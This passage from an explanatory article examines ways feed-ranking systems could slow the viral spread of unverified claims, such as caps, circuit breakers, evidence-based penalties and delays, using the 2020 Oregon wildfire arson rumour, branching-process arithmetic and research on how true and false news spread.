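# Limiting viral amplification when evidence lags: design options for feed ranking and their side effects

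## What does it mean for reach to outrun evidence?

Social media feeds and messaging apps can carry a claim to a very large audience within hours. Checking whether the claim is true usually takes longer, because someone has to call a witness, read a document or wait for an investigation to end. Limits on viral amplification are rules that slow or cap a post's spread during that interval without deleting it. They differ a good deal in what triggers them and in how much a platform has to know about a post before acting.

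In September 2020, while wildfires were driving people from their homes in western Oregon, a rumour spread that left-wing activists had started the fires. On September 9 Paul Romero, who had lost that year's Republican Senate primary in the state, wrote on Twitter (now X) that the Douglas County sheriff had six "antifa" (anti-fascist) arsonists in custody. The sheriff's office denied it the next day. By the time the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the tweet false on September 11, users had shared it more than 10,000 times (Funke, 2020, *Oregon law enforcement does not have six 'antifa arsonists' in custody*). The same day, the FBI's Portland office said it had investigated several reports of extremists setting fires and found them untrue (OPB, 2020). When Facebook began removing posts that spread the rumour on September 12, hundreds of thousands of people had already seen them, according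 to MPR News' *Can circuit breakers stop viral rumors on Facebook, Twitter?* (2020).

The rumour took up emergency services' time. Questions about it swamped 911 dispatchers in Douglas County and, according to the BBC's *Oregon wildfires*, the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jackson County. A state police captain received about a hundred emails and had to find people to look into the claims. *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer* (Roberts, 2020) reports that firefighters also lost time to nuisance calls. These accounts don't quantify the time lost, but Facebook said it removed the posts because they were diverting fire and police crews. Armed men looking for arsonists also confronted reporters near the town of Molalla, according to The Intercept (2020).

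### How a feed chooses what to show

A ranking system is the software that chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. The large platforms build theirs in much the same way. A Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms describes a common sequence in which the system selects candidate posts, ranks them, and assembles the feed.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook ranks posts from a user's own connections. The system first gathers everything that the user's friends, pages and groups have shared, and a lightweight model cuts this to about 500 posts. Other models then predict what the user would do with each post. In a longer account, Meta mentions more than 100 such models, including ones that predict whether the user will comment, share the post or spend time looking at it. The system combines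 the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by that score. It then makes some adjustments, so that one page does not fill the screen, before adding recommended posts and advertisements.

X works similarly, and because the company has published much of its code, outsiders can write down the scoring step. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe a system that collects about 1,500 candidates, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows, and gives each the score

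S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. For example, if a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post that a user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to would score (1 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.3. X's real weights also favour replies over likes. Li and Gao reconstruct code from 2023. In January 2026, X released a new version that uses a different prediction model but keeps the same additive form.

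Engagement means what users do with a post, such as liking, resharing or replying to it, and how long they view it. Platforms rank by engagement largely because they have no better measure. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that a company may care about advertising revenue or whether people come back, but has no good way to trace either to a single post. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post.

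Those reactions affect who sees the post next. Facebook's inputs include a post's total likes and comments, and the ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* says that if many people have interacted with an Instagram post in a positive way, it will appear higher in a person's feed. Early reactions matter most for getting this started. A new post has no history, so the system judges it mainly by its content, and as reactions come in, Narayanan writes, the record of behaviour matters more. A post that does well with its first viewers gets more viewers, some of whom react too.

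Resharing creates a second loop. Each person who reshares a post shows it to their followers, who can reshare it too. Claims spread the same way when people forward them in messaging apps, even without a ranking system.

### Reach, amplification and cascades

Reach is the number of people who have seen a post. Researchers always report it for a set period, such as a day, because the number only goes up.

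Amplification is harder to define, because it implies a comparison with some unamplified state. *Lecture II* (2024), on the distribution of attention, gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies whatever people pin to it compared with having no board. The lecture therefore separates passive amplification, which brings an audience together, from active amplification, which distributes content to members of that audience. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, doubted that the word belonged in legislation, because its meaning can be so unclear. A fairly simple baseline is enough for studying damping. Amplification is the reach that a ranking system or sharing tool adds beyond what the author's own followers would give. If 40,000 people see a post and 1,000 of them follow its author, the other 39,000 are amplification.

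Empirical work often uses a narrower measure. Huszár and colleagues introduced the amplification ratio in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which compared users whose feeds Twitter ranked with a control group whose feeds ran in reverse chronological order. After adjusting for the size of the groups, the ratio is

reach in the ranked group ÷ reach in the chronological group − 1

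Zero means ranking made no difference, and 50% means ranking increased the posts' reach by half. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) adapts this measure to X by comparing how often a type of content appears in an account's ranked "For You" feed and in its chronological "Following" feed. The chronological feed still includes whatever the followed accounts have reshared, so the ratio measures the effect of ranking but leaves out most of the effect of resharing.

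A cascade is the set of reshares that starts from one post, and it branches like a family tree. Its depth is the number of reshares in its longest chain from one person to the next, and its breadth is how many people each sharer passes the post to. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measure breadth for a whole cascade, as the largest number of reposts at any one level of the tree. A celebrity's post that thousands of fans repost directly is broad and shallow, while a rumour that travels from friend to friend is deep. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new shares that one share produces, and a cascade keeps growing only while R stays above 1.

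### Evidence, popularity and the unsupported claim

Evidence here means anything available to the platform at that moment that supports or undermines a post's claim, such as a source that confirms it, a fact-check or an independent report. Engagement instead records that people enjoyed a post, wanted others to see it, or wanted to argue with it. Replies, as Slaughter and colleagues point out, may express agreement, disagreement or confusion. None of the 10,000 shares of Romero's tweet added a fact about who was in custody in Douglas County, but a ranking system of the kind just described would still count every one of them in the tweet's favour.

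Facebook's ranking does use some evidence. Meta lists among its signals whether an independent fact-checker has rated the content false or partly false. But this signal is unavailable until someone rates the content, and Li and Gao note that when a feed recommends a fresh post, no verdict on its claim exists yet. They instead use source credibility, a rating of the publisher that a post links to. This helps somewhat with news articles, but it would not have helped with Romero's tweet, which cited a pallet company and a sheriff.

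Posts can also carry material that only resembles evidence. During the fires, somebody forged a Medford police graphic announcing five arrests. In Molalla, the police had asked residents to report suspicious activity because they were concerned about looters. An activist posted an image of this genuine request as proof of antifa arson, although it did not support that claim. Nearly 3,000 people shared the image, The Intercept reported.

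The Oregon rumours also show why "false" and "not yet supported" should be treated separately. The claim that six people were in custody was false, and one call to the sheriff's office could settle it. The wider claim, that activists had set the fires, was harder to check. On September 10 a spokeswoman for the state forestry department told PolitiFact that many fires were still under investigation, though she had seen nothing to suggest a coordinated political campaign. The authorities in Jackson County had opened an arson inquiry into one of them, the Almeda Fire, and the local police chief had some leads, none of which pointed to antifa. Another rumour, that activists were cutting down utility poles, may have started when a sheriff's captain described such reports at a public meeting. The captain called them unconfirmed, according to *No evidence for rumor that Antifa cut down utility poles*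 (Funke, 2020), but the rumour spread without that qualification.

A claim is false when evidence shows it to be wrong, and unsupported when the evidence so far does not establish it. Many unsupported claims turn out to be true. A resident's post that a fire has just jumped the road is, for the first half hour, about as unsupported as a rumour that arsonists started it. Damping acts on unsupported claims, so it will hold back some true and urgent posts along with the false ones. Much of the argument over particular designs is about how much harm this does and to whom.

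### Two clocks

The first timescale is how quickly a post collects its views. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of random samples of new tweets in January 2023. On average, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting. In a second sample of about 5,000 tweets, followed for eleven hours and checked again at 24, the median half-life was about 80 minutes, meaning that half of the tweets had collected half of their first day's views by then. Only 5.5% added more than 50% to their first day's views over the next two days.

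These figures are almost four years old, and X has changed its prediction model since. They also describe ordinary tweets, which in the first sample had a median of seven views after half an hour. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some tweets take off days or months after posting, and Romero's was still circulating after two days. The posts that most need checking may well leave more time to check them than these figures suggest.

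The second clock times the checking. It starts when somebody notices the post, and for most posts it never starts. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) write in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* that fact-checkers, professional or volunteer, cannot realistically verify all or even most content. They studied Community Notes, the programme in which volunteers on X write short corrections and the platform displays those that raters of differing views find helpful. Their raw data held about 5.9 million user requests for a note and about 673,000 notes calling a post misleading. The difference between these numbers does not measure a backlog, because many requests concern the same few famous posts.

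Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note in spring 2023 with a weighted combination of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was up, it cut further reposts by 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because so much of the resharing had happened before the note appeared.

A platform can respond by checking a post faster or by slowing its spread. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, suggests both and notes that recommending new content more slowly would give moderators more time to step in.

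### Damping, removal and labelling

Damping is any rule that slows the growth of a post's reach without deleting the post. Removal makes the post unavailable to everyone, including people who look for it, so it requires a firm judgement that the post breaks a rule. A label gives readers information and lets them decide. It doesn't directly change the post's ranking score, although people may share a labelled post less. A damped post stays on its author's page, but the platform stops pushing it. "They don't need to take it down, but they can stop promoting it," Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Roberts.

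Facebook used all three measures during the Oregon fires. It put warnings on some posts that its fact-checkers had found false and reduced their distribution, then turned to removal a few days later. Proposals to close the gap between reach and evidence would apply damping earlier, before fact-checkers have reached a verdict. Early damping is also the least conspicuous of the three measures. The reach of posts varies so much anyway that, as Narayanan points out, an author can easily miss a demotion or suspect one that never happened.

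The designs fall into four families. Amplification caps set a fixed upper limit on forwarding, resharing or recommended reach, and can work without information about what a post claims. Circuit breakers, borrowed from stock exchanges, suspend or reduce a post's amplification when it grows very fast, until somebody has reviewed it. Gates are parts of the scoring formula that hold a post's score down until it meets a stated condition. In the version Li and Gao propose, the condition is a high enough forecast of replies and quotes, which is still a forecast of engagement. Diversity requirements make a feed, or the set of people supporting a post, include a minimum variety of sources, authors or viewpoints.

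## How does damping change the growth of a cascade?

A small cut in how many people see each share can remove most of a cascade's eventual audience, because the cut applies again at every round of resharing. Researchers often model this with a branching process, in which each member of one generation produces a random number of members of the next. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) argues that information spreads enough like an infection for the model to apply, at least to the first stages of a cascade on Twitter. Researchers have also fitted related models to large events, such as the spread of rumours about the 2020 US election in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*.

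The simplest version needs two numbers. If n people see each share, and each of them reshares with probability s, then one share produces on average

R = n × s

new shares. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) follows an email marketing campaign in which about 24,000 people received a message from someone else and 2,002 of them passed it on, so s was roughly 8%. On a public feed n is usually much larger and s much smaller.

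If each share leads to R reshares on average, a single initial share leads to an average of R^k new shares in the kth round of resharing. A cascade therefore keeps growing only while R is above 1. When R is below 1, the whole cascade averages 1 ÷ (1 − R) shares, including the first.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people see each share and 1.5% of them reshare, so R = 100 × 0.015 = 1.5. Counting the original post as the first share, ten rounds of resharing give

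1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹⁰ = (1.5¹¹ − 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 171 shares

and 171 × 100 = 17,100 views. (Someone who sees two of the shares counts twice.)

If the platform cuts the views per share by 10%, n falls to 90 and R to 1.35:

(1.35¹¹ − 1) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 74.7 shares, and 74.7 × 90 ≈ 6,700 views

A 10% cut has removed about 61% of the views. With a 40% cut, n is 60 and R is 0.9:

(1 − 0.9¹¹) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9 shares, and 6.9 × 60 ≈ 410 views

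This cascade is dying out, and letting it run forever would add fewer than 200 views.

These are averages, and individual posts vary widely. Even when R is 1.5, a post has a 22% chance of getting no reshares from its first 100 viewers, and about four in ten posts with that R eventually die out by chance alone.

An R of 1.5 over ten rounds is also unusually high. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga et al., 2020) reconstructed retweet trees from two datasets and found an average R of 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 same-sex marriage referendum and 0.90 for tweets from October 2010 that contained web links. The second dataset over-represents large cascades, so 0.90 is probably too high for an ordinary link. Both datasets predate the ranking code that X published in 2023.

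Damping most affects posts close to the threshold. With n at 100 and R at 0.9, a cascade that runs to its end averages 1,000 views, and a 10% cut in views per share reduces that to about 470. If R starts at 0.46, the same cut reduces the average from about 185 views to about 154. Mild damping therefore makes little difference for most posts.

### Why a late brake saves less

In a growing cascade, most of the views come at the end. The tenth round alone supplies a third of the 17,100 views in the example. If the platform stops all resharing after five rounds, the total is

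(1.5⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 20.8 shares, and 20.8 × 100 ≈ 2,080 views

A 40% cut that begins at the same point prevents fewer views, because 11.4 people have already reshared the post for round six. Their shares get 60 views each, or 683 in all, and the next four rounds bring 615, 554, 498 and 448. With the first 2,080 views, the total is about 4,880. The table repeats this calculation for other starting points and shows how far each total falls below 17,100 views.

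| Brake starts after | Resharing stops completely | Each later share gets 60 views |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 475 views (97% saved) | 1,630 views (90% saved) |
| Round 5 | 2,080 views (88% saved) | 4,880 views (71% saved) |
| Round 8 | 7,490 views (56% saved) | 11,870 views (31% saved) |

Damping can reduce the views of real posts by less than this, because many get their views early. In the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues tracked in January 2023, views grew by a median factor of 3.75 between about 20 minutes and 24 hours. A complete stop at 20 minutes could therefore have prevented at most 73% of the typical tweet's first-day views.

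Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, estimated how delay weakens the effect of damping on posts that went viral. They took 37 popular articles from the winter of 2019–20 that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, traced who had shared them on Twitter, and simulated what would have happened if the platform had made those tweets 75% less likely to appear in feeds. Their outcome was exposure among users likely to believe the article, which they estimated from surveys. Immediate damping reduced this exposure by 68% on average. Damping that began after one hour still reduced it by 60% or more, but damping that began after ten hours reduced it by 25% or less. The simulation assumes that every follower of an account eventually sees what it posts, so the percentages are more useful than the absolute numbers.

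### Writing damping as a penalty

Slowing every post equally would reduce the spread of true and false claims alike. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, simulated a network in which a prompt sometimes stopped users from resharing. By itself, the prompt reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, since the prompt appeared regardless of a post's quality, but a real platform that slowed every post equally would face the same problem. Average quality rose only when some users also learned from the prompt to choose better posts. As of November 2025, a real-world test was still the researchers' next step (University of Copenhagen, 2025).

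A more selective rule would make the brake depend on evidence. One way to write it is

damped score = S − λ × max(0, reach growth − evidence growth)

Here S is the ordinary engagement score, and both growth rates cover the same period, such as the past hour. The "max" means that a post isn't penalized as long as its evidence grows at least as fast as its reach. This formula is an illustration, not any platform's actual rule.

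The parameter λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if a post has a score of 0.3 and its reach grew by 80% in the past hour while its evidence grew by 20%, the excess is 0.6. With λ at 0.2, the damped score is 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18, and with λ at 0.5 it is zero. Setting λ to zero switches the damping off, while a very large λ works almost like a ban on growing faster than the evidence. At any moderate setting, enough predicted likes and reposts can outweigh the penalty. Li and Gao make the same objection to additive scores in general, because they let one kind of reaction make up for the lack of another.

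Machine learning researchers call a penalty of this shape regularisation. They often add a penalty for large coefficients to the error a model is trained to minimise, so that the model does not fit quirks of its training data. *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation* (2026) gives an example from a recommender system, where the penalty shrinks coefficients toward zero and the predicted ratings generally come out below the true ones. The comparison with damping is a bit loose, because regularisation normally changes how a model learns, whereas damping adjusts a score the model has already produced.

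In both cases, λ is hard to choose. *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) tests a penalty on general popularity in a system that predicts personal taste. The best strength was 0.1 on one dataset, 0.2 on another and 0.3 on a third, and on the first two a stronger penalty made the recommendations less accurate. A platform would have to decide what to measure, then find its own value by experiment.

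### Growth of evidence or amount of evidence?

The formula above has a more serious flaw. Suppose a post about the 1969 Moon landing becomes popular on the anniversary. Its reach might grow tenfold in an hour, but the evidence for the landing is decades old and doesn't grow, so the rule would penalise the post even though the landing is thoroughly documented. It would treat a post about a long-debunked hoax the same way, because there is no new evidence about that either.

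By contrast, thinly supported claims can easily avoid the penalty. A rumour that goes from one anonymous source to two has doubled its evidence, so its reach could also double without being penalised. Someone who wanted to protect a false claim could start with almost no evidence and add weak sources one at a time.

What matters is how much evidence a claim has, rather than how quickly the evidence is arriving. A better rule sets a ceiling on reach that rises with the amount of evidence:

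damped score = S − λ × max(0, reach ÷ ceiling − 1)

For example, a platform might allow 2,000 views for a claim with no support and 20,000 for one with an independent confirmation, and remove the ceiling once several good sources agree. Evidence against the claim would lower the ceiling. The Moon landing post would have no ceiling. The cascade in the worked example would pass 2,000 views in its fifth round, and its score would then fall until somebody confirmed the claim.

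A true but unconfirmed warning would reach the same ceiling as a rumour. A large initial allowance means rumours can spread some way before damping takes effect, while a small one makes urgent warnings depend on fast confirmation. The rule also assumes that a platform can measure the amount of evidence, which is much harder than counting views.

### Caps, penalties and delays

A hard cap limits n directly, and it affects people unequally. If 99 of 100 sharers reach 50 people each and one reaches 5,050, the average is 100, as in the worked example. A 40% cut for everyone lowers the average to 60 and R to 0.9. A cap of 60 views per share lowers the average to about 50 and R to 0.75. The cap does not affect the 99 smaller sharers, but the large account loses nearly all of its audience, even when what it shares is true.

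Caps are also the natural choice where a platform can't read the posts. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so it can't score their claims. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, report that a user can forward a message to at most five groups, or to only one if the message has already been forwarded several times. Moving from five groups to one divides n by five if the groups are the same size, but it doesn't limit how many people are in each group. In their sample from northern India, the median group had 104 members, and with s at 0.015 a single group of that size would still give an R of about 1.56. The theory of how messages become distorted as people pass them on provides a separate justification for caps.

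A gradual penalty avoids the sudden stop, but it may not bring R below 1. That requires n, the number of people who see each reshare, to fall below 1 ÷ s, where s is the fraction of viewers who reshare. If 1.5% of viewers reshare a post, n must be under 67. If 3% reshare a more exciting post, n must be under 34, and a 40% cut from 100 to 60 would leave R at 1.8. The posts that most need slowing may therefore need a much larger penalty than the average post.

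Delays work differently because they change neither n nor s. Epidemiologists call the time between one infection and the infection it causes the generation interval, and *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains how it connects the reproduction number to the speed of an outbreak. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the relationship as R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and every interval has the same length T. If R is 1.5 and rounds are one hour apart, the number of new shares doubles about every 1.7 hours. If a delay increases the time between rounds to two hours, the doubling time rises to about 3.4 hours.

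If nothing else happens, the delayed cascade still reaches 17,100 views, but in 20 hours instead of ten. The benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. If a fact-check stops the resharing after ten hours, the delayed post has been through only five rounds and has about 2,080 views. *Reducing COVID-19 Misinformation Spread by Introducing Information Diffusion Delay Using Agent-based Modeling* (2024) finds a similar benefit in simulation, where a longer delay allowed the model's moderating agents to handle more of the misinformation passing between communities. If nobody checks the post, a delay mostly postpones the spread, although people will lose interest in some posts in the meantime.

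### What the simple model leaves out

The branching model assumes an endless supply of people who have not seen the post, but in a real community that supply runs down. *Epidemiological models in health misinformation propagation of Mpox conversations* (Duruaku, Agboola and Ajao, 2026) uses the standard equations for an epidemic, in which new sharers appear in proportion to the number of current sharers multiplied by the number of people not yet exposed. If R starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 once a third of the community has seen the post. Saturation therefore limits the largest cascades even without damping. Temporary damping can also leave a large unexposed audience, among whom the post may start growing again when the damping ends. One weakness of these equations is that they assume everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The paper fitted them to 5,787 tweets, mostly from a single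 day, which can't test that assumption.

Very large accounts cause a bigger error. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool, summarises research by Goel and colleagues showing that popular content on Twitter usually owed its success to accounts with large followings. *Attentional DoS* (2026) similarly reports that when an account on X reposts the same post repeatedly, the post's final readership depends on how many people the account usually reaches, not on how often it reposts.

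As a result, discouraging resharing reduces exposure much less than the model predicts. In the worked example, making everyone 75% less likely to reshare would lower R to 0.375 and cut views from 17,100 to 160. When Tokita and colleagues applied the same reduction to retweets of the 37 false articles they studied, exposure among likely believers fell by at most 16.5% on average. Accounts with many followers had often shared the articles early, so a large audience saw them without any retweeting. Reducing the tweets' visibility worked better because it also affected the original posts.

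A post can keep gaining views after people stop resharing it if the feed recommends it to strangers. Ranking systems also increase the number of views per share for posts that do well. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users who reacted to posts at random. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later exposure reached 0.98 by the time the post was two hours old. The correlation peaked at about 0.77 when the feed prioritized followed accounts, but this reduction disappeared in larger simulated networks. A limit on recommendations would have to take effect within those first hours, before chance differences between posts became permanent.

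Finally, the model leaves out who is connected to whom. Gleeson and colleagues point out that people who follow many accounts receive more messages and often have many followers, so the average person who passes on a message may have a larger audience than the average user. They also fitted their data better by assuming that people who follow more accounts are less likely to reshare any one message, so n and s are not independent.

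Boots's *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (October 2026) compares the effect of amplification across network structures. The simulations spread a false claim about a company among 1,000 agents for 20 time steps. At the low amplification setting, agents encountered the claim mainly through their neighbours. At the high setting, a claim that passed a threshold of sharing or engagement also reached many agents beyond the sharers' neighbours. The table shows the peak share of agents who believed the claim when nobody intervened.

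| Network | Low amplification | High amplification | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered into communities | 54.6% | 82.7% | 28.1 |
| Polarised | 54.8% | 77.8% | 23.0 |
| Random | 75.9% | 89.8% | 13.9 |
| Dominated by influencers | 92.6% | 95.2% | 2.6 |
| Scale-free (a few highly connected hubs) | 96.0% | 97.8% | 1.8 |

Amplification mattered most where the claim would otherwise have stayed inside one community, because it spread the claim to other communities. In networks with hubs, nearly everyone believed the claim even without amplification. Damping a feed's recommendations may therefore do most to contain rumours that start in fairly closed groups, and much less once a celebrity has posted them.

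The ranking of the networks is more credible than the exact percentages. Boots ran each condition only five times, assumed the agents' behaviour, and represented the platform with a single visibility setting instead of a ranking system. The increases in the hub networks were small partly because belief could hardly rise above 96%. The low setting still let hubs pass the claim to all their neighbours, so the simulations don't test a cap on the hubs' own reach.

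## Is fast growth a sign that a post is false?

Slowing the fastest-growing posts makes a feed more accurate only if those posts are more often false or poorly supported than others. The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which found that false news on Twitter travelled farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news.

The researchers began with claims that six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had investigated. They searched Twitter's records from 2006 to 2017 for replies that linked to one of these sites, identified the tweet each reply was answering, and gathered that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people. They call these cascades "stories" in the abstract, but many repeat the same claim, and Science News puts the number of distinct stories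 at about 2,400.

For each cascade they measured its size, depth and greatest breadth, and how long it took to grow. Size is the number of people who took part, not the number who saw the post. They also measured structural virality, the average distance between two people in the tree, which is low when everyone retweets the original directly and high when the post spreads through long chains of retweets.

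Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 retweets. The gap was widest for political news. Bots didn't explain the gap, since they sped up true and false stories about equally. Large accounts didn't explain it either, because the people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status, the researchers estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one.

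A difference of that size can produce a much larger difference in audience. If true stories had an R of 0.5 and false ones had an R of 0.85, which is 70% higher, the average cascade would contain 2 shares for a true story and 6.7 for a false one.

Novelty may partly explain why false rumours spread faster. Vosoughi and colleagues compared rumours with the tweets that a sample of about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours resembled those tweets less than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty causes retweets. If it does, fast growth may be a better sign that a claim is new than that it is false, and true reports of breaking news are also new.

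### The effect of choosing which stories to study

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody doubts. The true stories in the 2018 study were therefore rumours that turned out to be true, and the sample left out the much larger body of news that nobody questioned. This means the study's figures can't be applied to all tweets. They would suggest that a tweet with 5,000 retweeters is almost certainly not true, even if it reports an election result or a celebrity wedding.

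Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether their finding depended on which rumours the six fact-checking organisations chose to cover. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three students then researched the rumours it found, discarding any that the organisations had covered. The students agreed on the veracity of 90% of 13,240 cascades, and the results were nearly identical to those from the fact-checked rumours. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on those choices. However, the test covered only rumours, and a feed also contains many other kinds of post.

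Studies that chose posts differently have found the opposite. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) used posts that volunteers had checked in the pilot of what became Community Notes, and estimated that misleading posts received 36.62% fewer retweets than posts the volunteers judged not misleading. One likely reason is that volunteers tended to check influential accounts, whereas professional fact-checkers often picked posts from smaller ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same reversal after controlling for the author's influence. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*, a study of vaccine misinformation on a Taiwanese forum, found almost no difference, with true threads averaging 2.39 reposts and misinformative ones 2.33.

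The evidence on speed is also mixed. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) reports that users shared false rumours somewhat sooner than true ones, although the average depth and the sharers' follower counts were nearly the same. But in the Twitter data behind *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020), the average time between posts was longer in false cascades. All these data predate X's current ranking system, so they can't show how false posts spread on it now.

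### Comparing cascades of equal size

In the 2018 data, the findings that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones partly overlap. A cascade of 10,000 people has to be deep or broad, or both. If false stories produce bigger cascades, they will also produce deeper and broader ones, even if they spread in the same way as true stories.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same cascades to test this. They paired each true cascade with a random false one of the same size and left out cascades without a match, as Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper explain. Among the matched pairs, the differences in shape disappeared. In the talk *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul concludes that size seems to drive the differences in speed as well. False stories reach 100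 people more often, but those that do look much like true stories that reach 100.

A small example shows why this happens. Take the model from the previous section, in which 100 people see each share and each of them reshares with probability s. Suppose a cascade ends with three shares, counting the original post. There are two possible shapes:

- In a chain, one viewer of the original reshares it, and one viewer of that reshare does the same. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways for this to happen.
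- In a star, two viewers of the original both reshare it. There are (100 × 99) ÷ 2 = 4,950 ways.

Both shapes involve 300 views, of which exactly two lead to a reshare, so each way of forming either shape has the same probability, s² × (1 − s)²⁹⁸. Chains are therefore about twice as common as stars, whatever the value of s. A more infectious post produces more large cascades, but the mix of shapes among its cascades of three shares is the same. Juul and Ugander show that this holds for cascades of any size in two standard models of contagion.

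Cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape after matching, which suggests that those kinds of content spread in different ways. True and false news seem to spread in the same way and to differ mainly in infectiousness (s in this model).

Ugander said in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that flagging long chains of reshares, or restraining accounts with large followings, would slow true and false news equally. This weakens the case for treating a long chain as a warning sign.

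However, matching drops the largest false cascades, which have no true counterpart, so it reveals little about them. It also compares whole cascades, whereas *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looks at individual retweets. It found that false rumours still drew more retweets after controlling for cascade size, and that the gap increased with depth in the retweet chain. Depth is also hard for outsiders to measure, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who passed a post to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

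Juul's talk leaves open whether a cascade's shape is a better sign that a post is false while the cascade is still growing, which is when a platform would need to decide whether to limit the post's spread.

### Popularity and luck

A post can grow fast because it is infectious, but also because it gets lucky early on and a system that favors popular posts then shows it to more people.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the classic demonstration, the Music Lab experiment. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants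 also saw how many times earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started at zero.

Because the worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, any difference between them came from chance and from people influencing one another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see the counts. In the worlds with visible counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. A second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, which strengthened both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in popularity.

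A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most of the songs, the false popularity became real over time.

More recently, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues ran an experiment on a working platform, Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other. In 2022 they gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions (*Good Question!*, published in 2026). The votes were unrelated to the questions' quality, but they raised the questions' rank and visibility and made it more likely that someone would answer.

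The problem is worse for factual claims than for songs. Downloads in the Music Lab were at least a noisy measure of how much people liked the music, but reshares don't measure whether a claim is true.

### How the structure of a platform changes the answer

How closely popularity matches quality may depend on which users can see which posts. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated four platform structures, each with 10,000 accounts. On the Reddit-like platform, people posted to groups and read posts in their own groups. The Facebook-like platform combined friends, groups and pages. On the Twitter-like platform, posts went to followers, and on the TikTok-like platform, any post could go to anyone.

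Every message had a random quality between −1 (misleading) and +1 (factual), and every user had a minimum quality for resharing. Each feed held ten messages, ranked either newest first or most reshared first. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table shows the average quality of what users viewed and the share of messages viewed by at least one user.

| Structure | Quality, newest first | Quality, most reshared first | Messages viewed, newest first | Messages viewed, most reshared first |
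|---|---|---|---|---|
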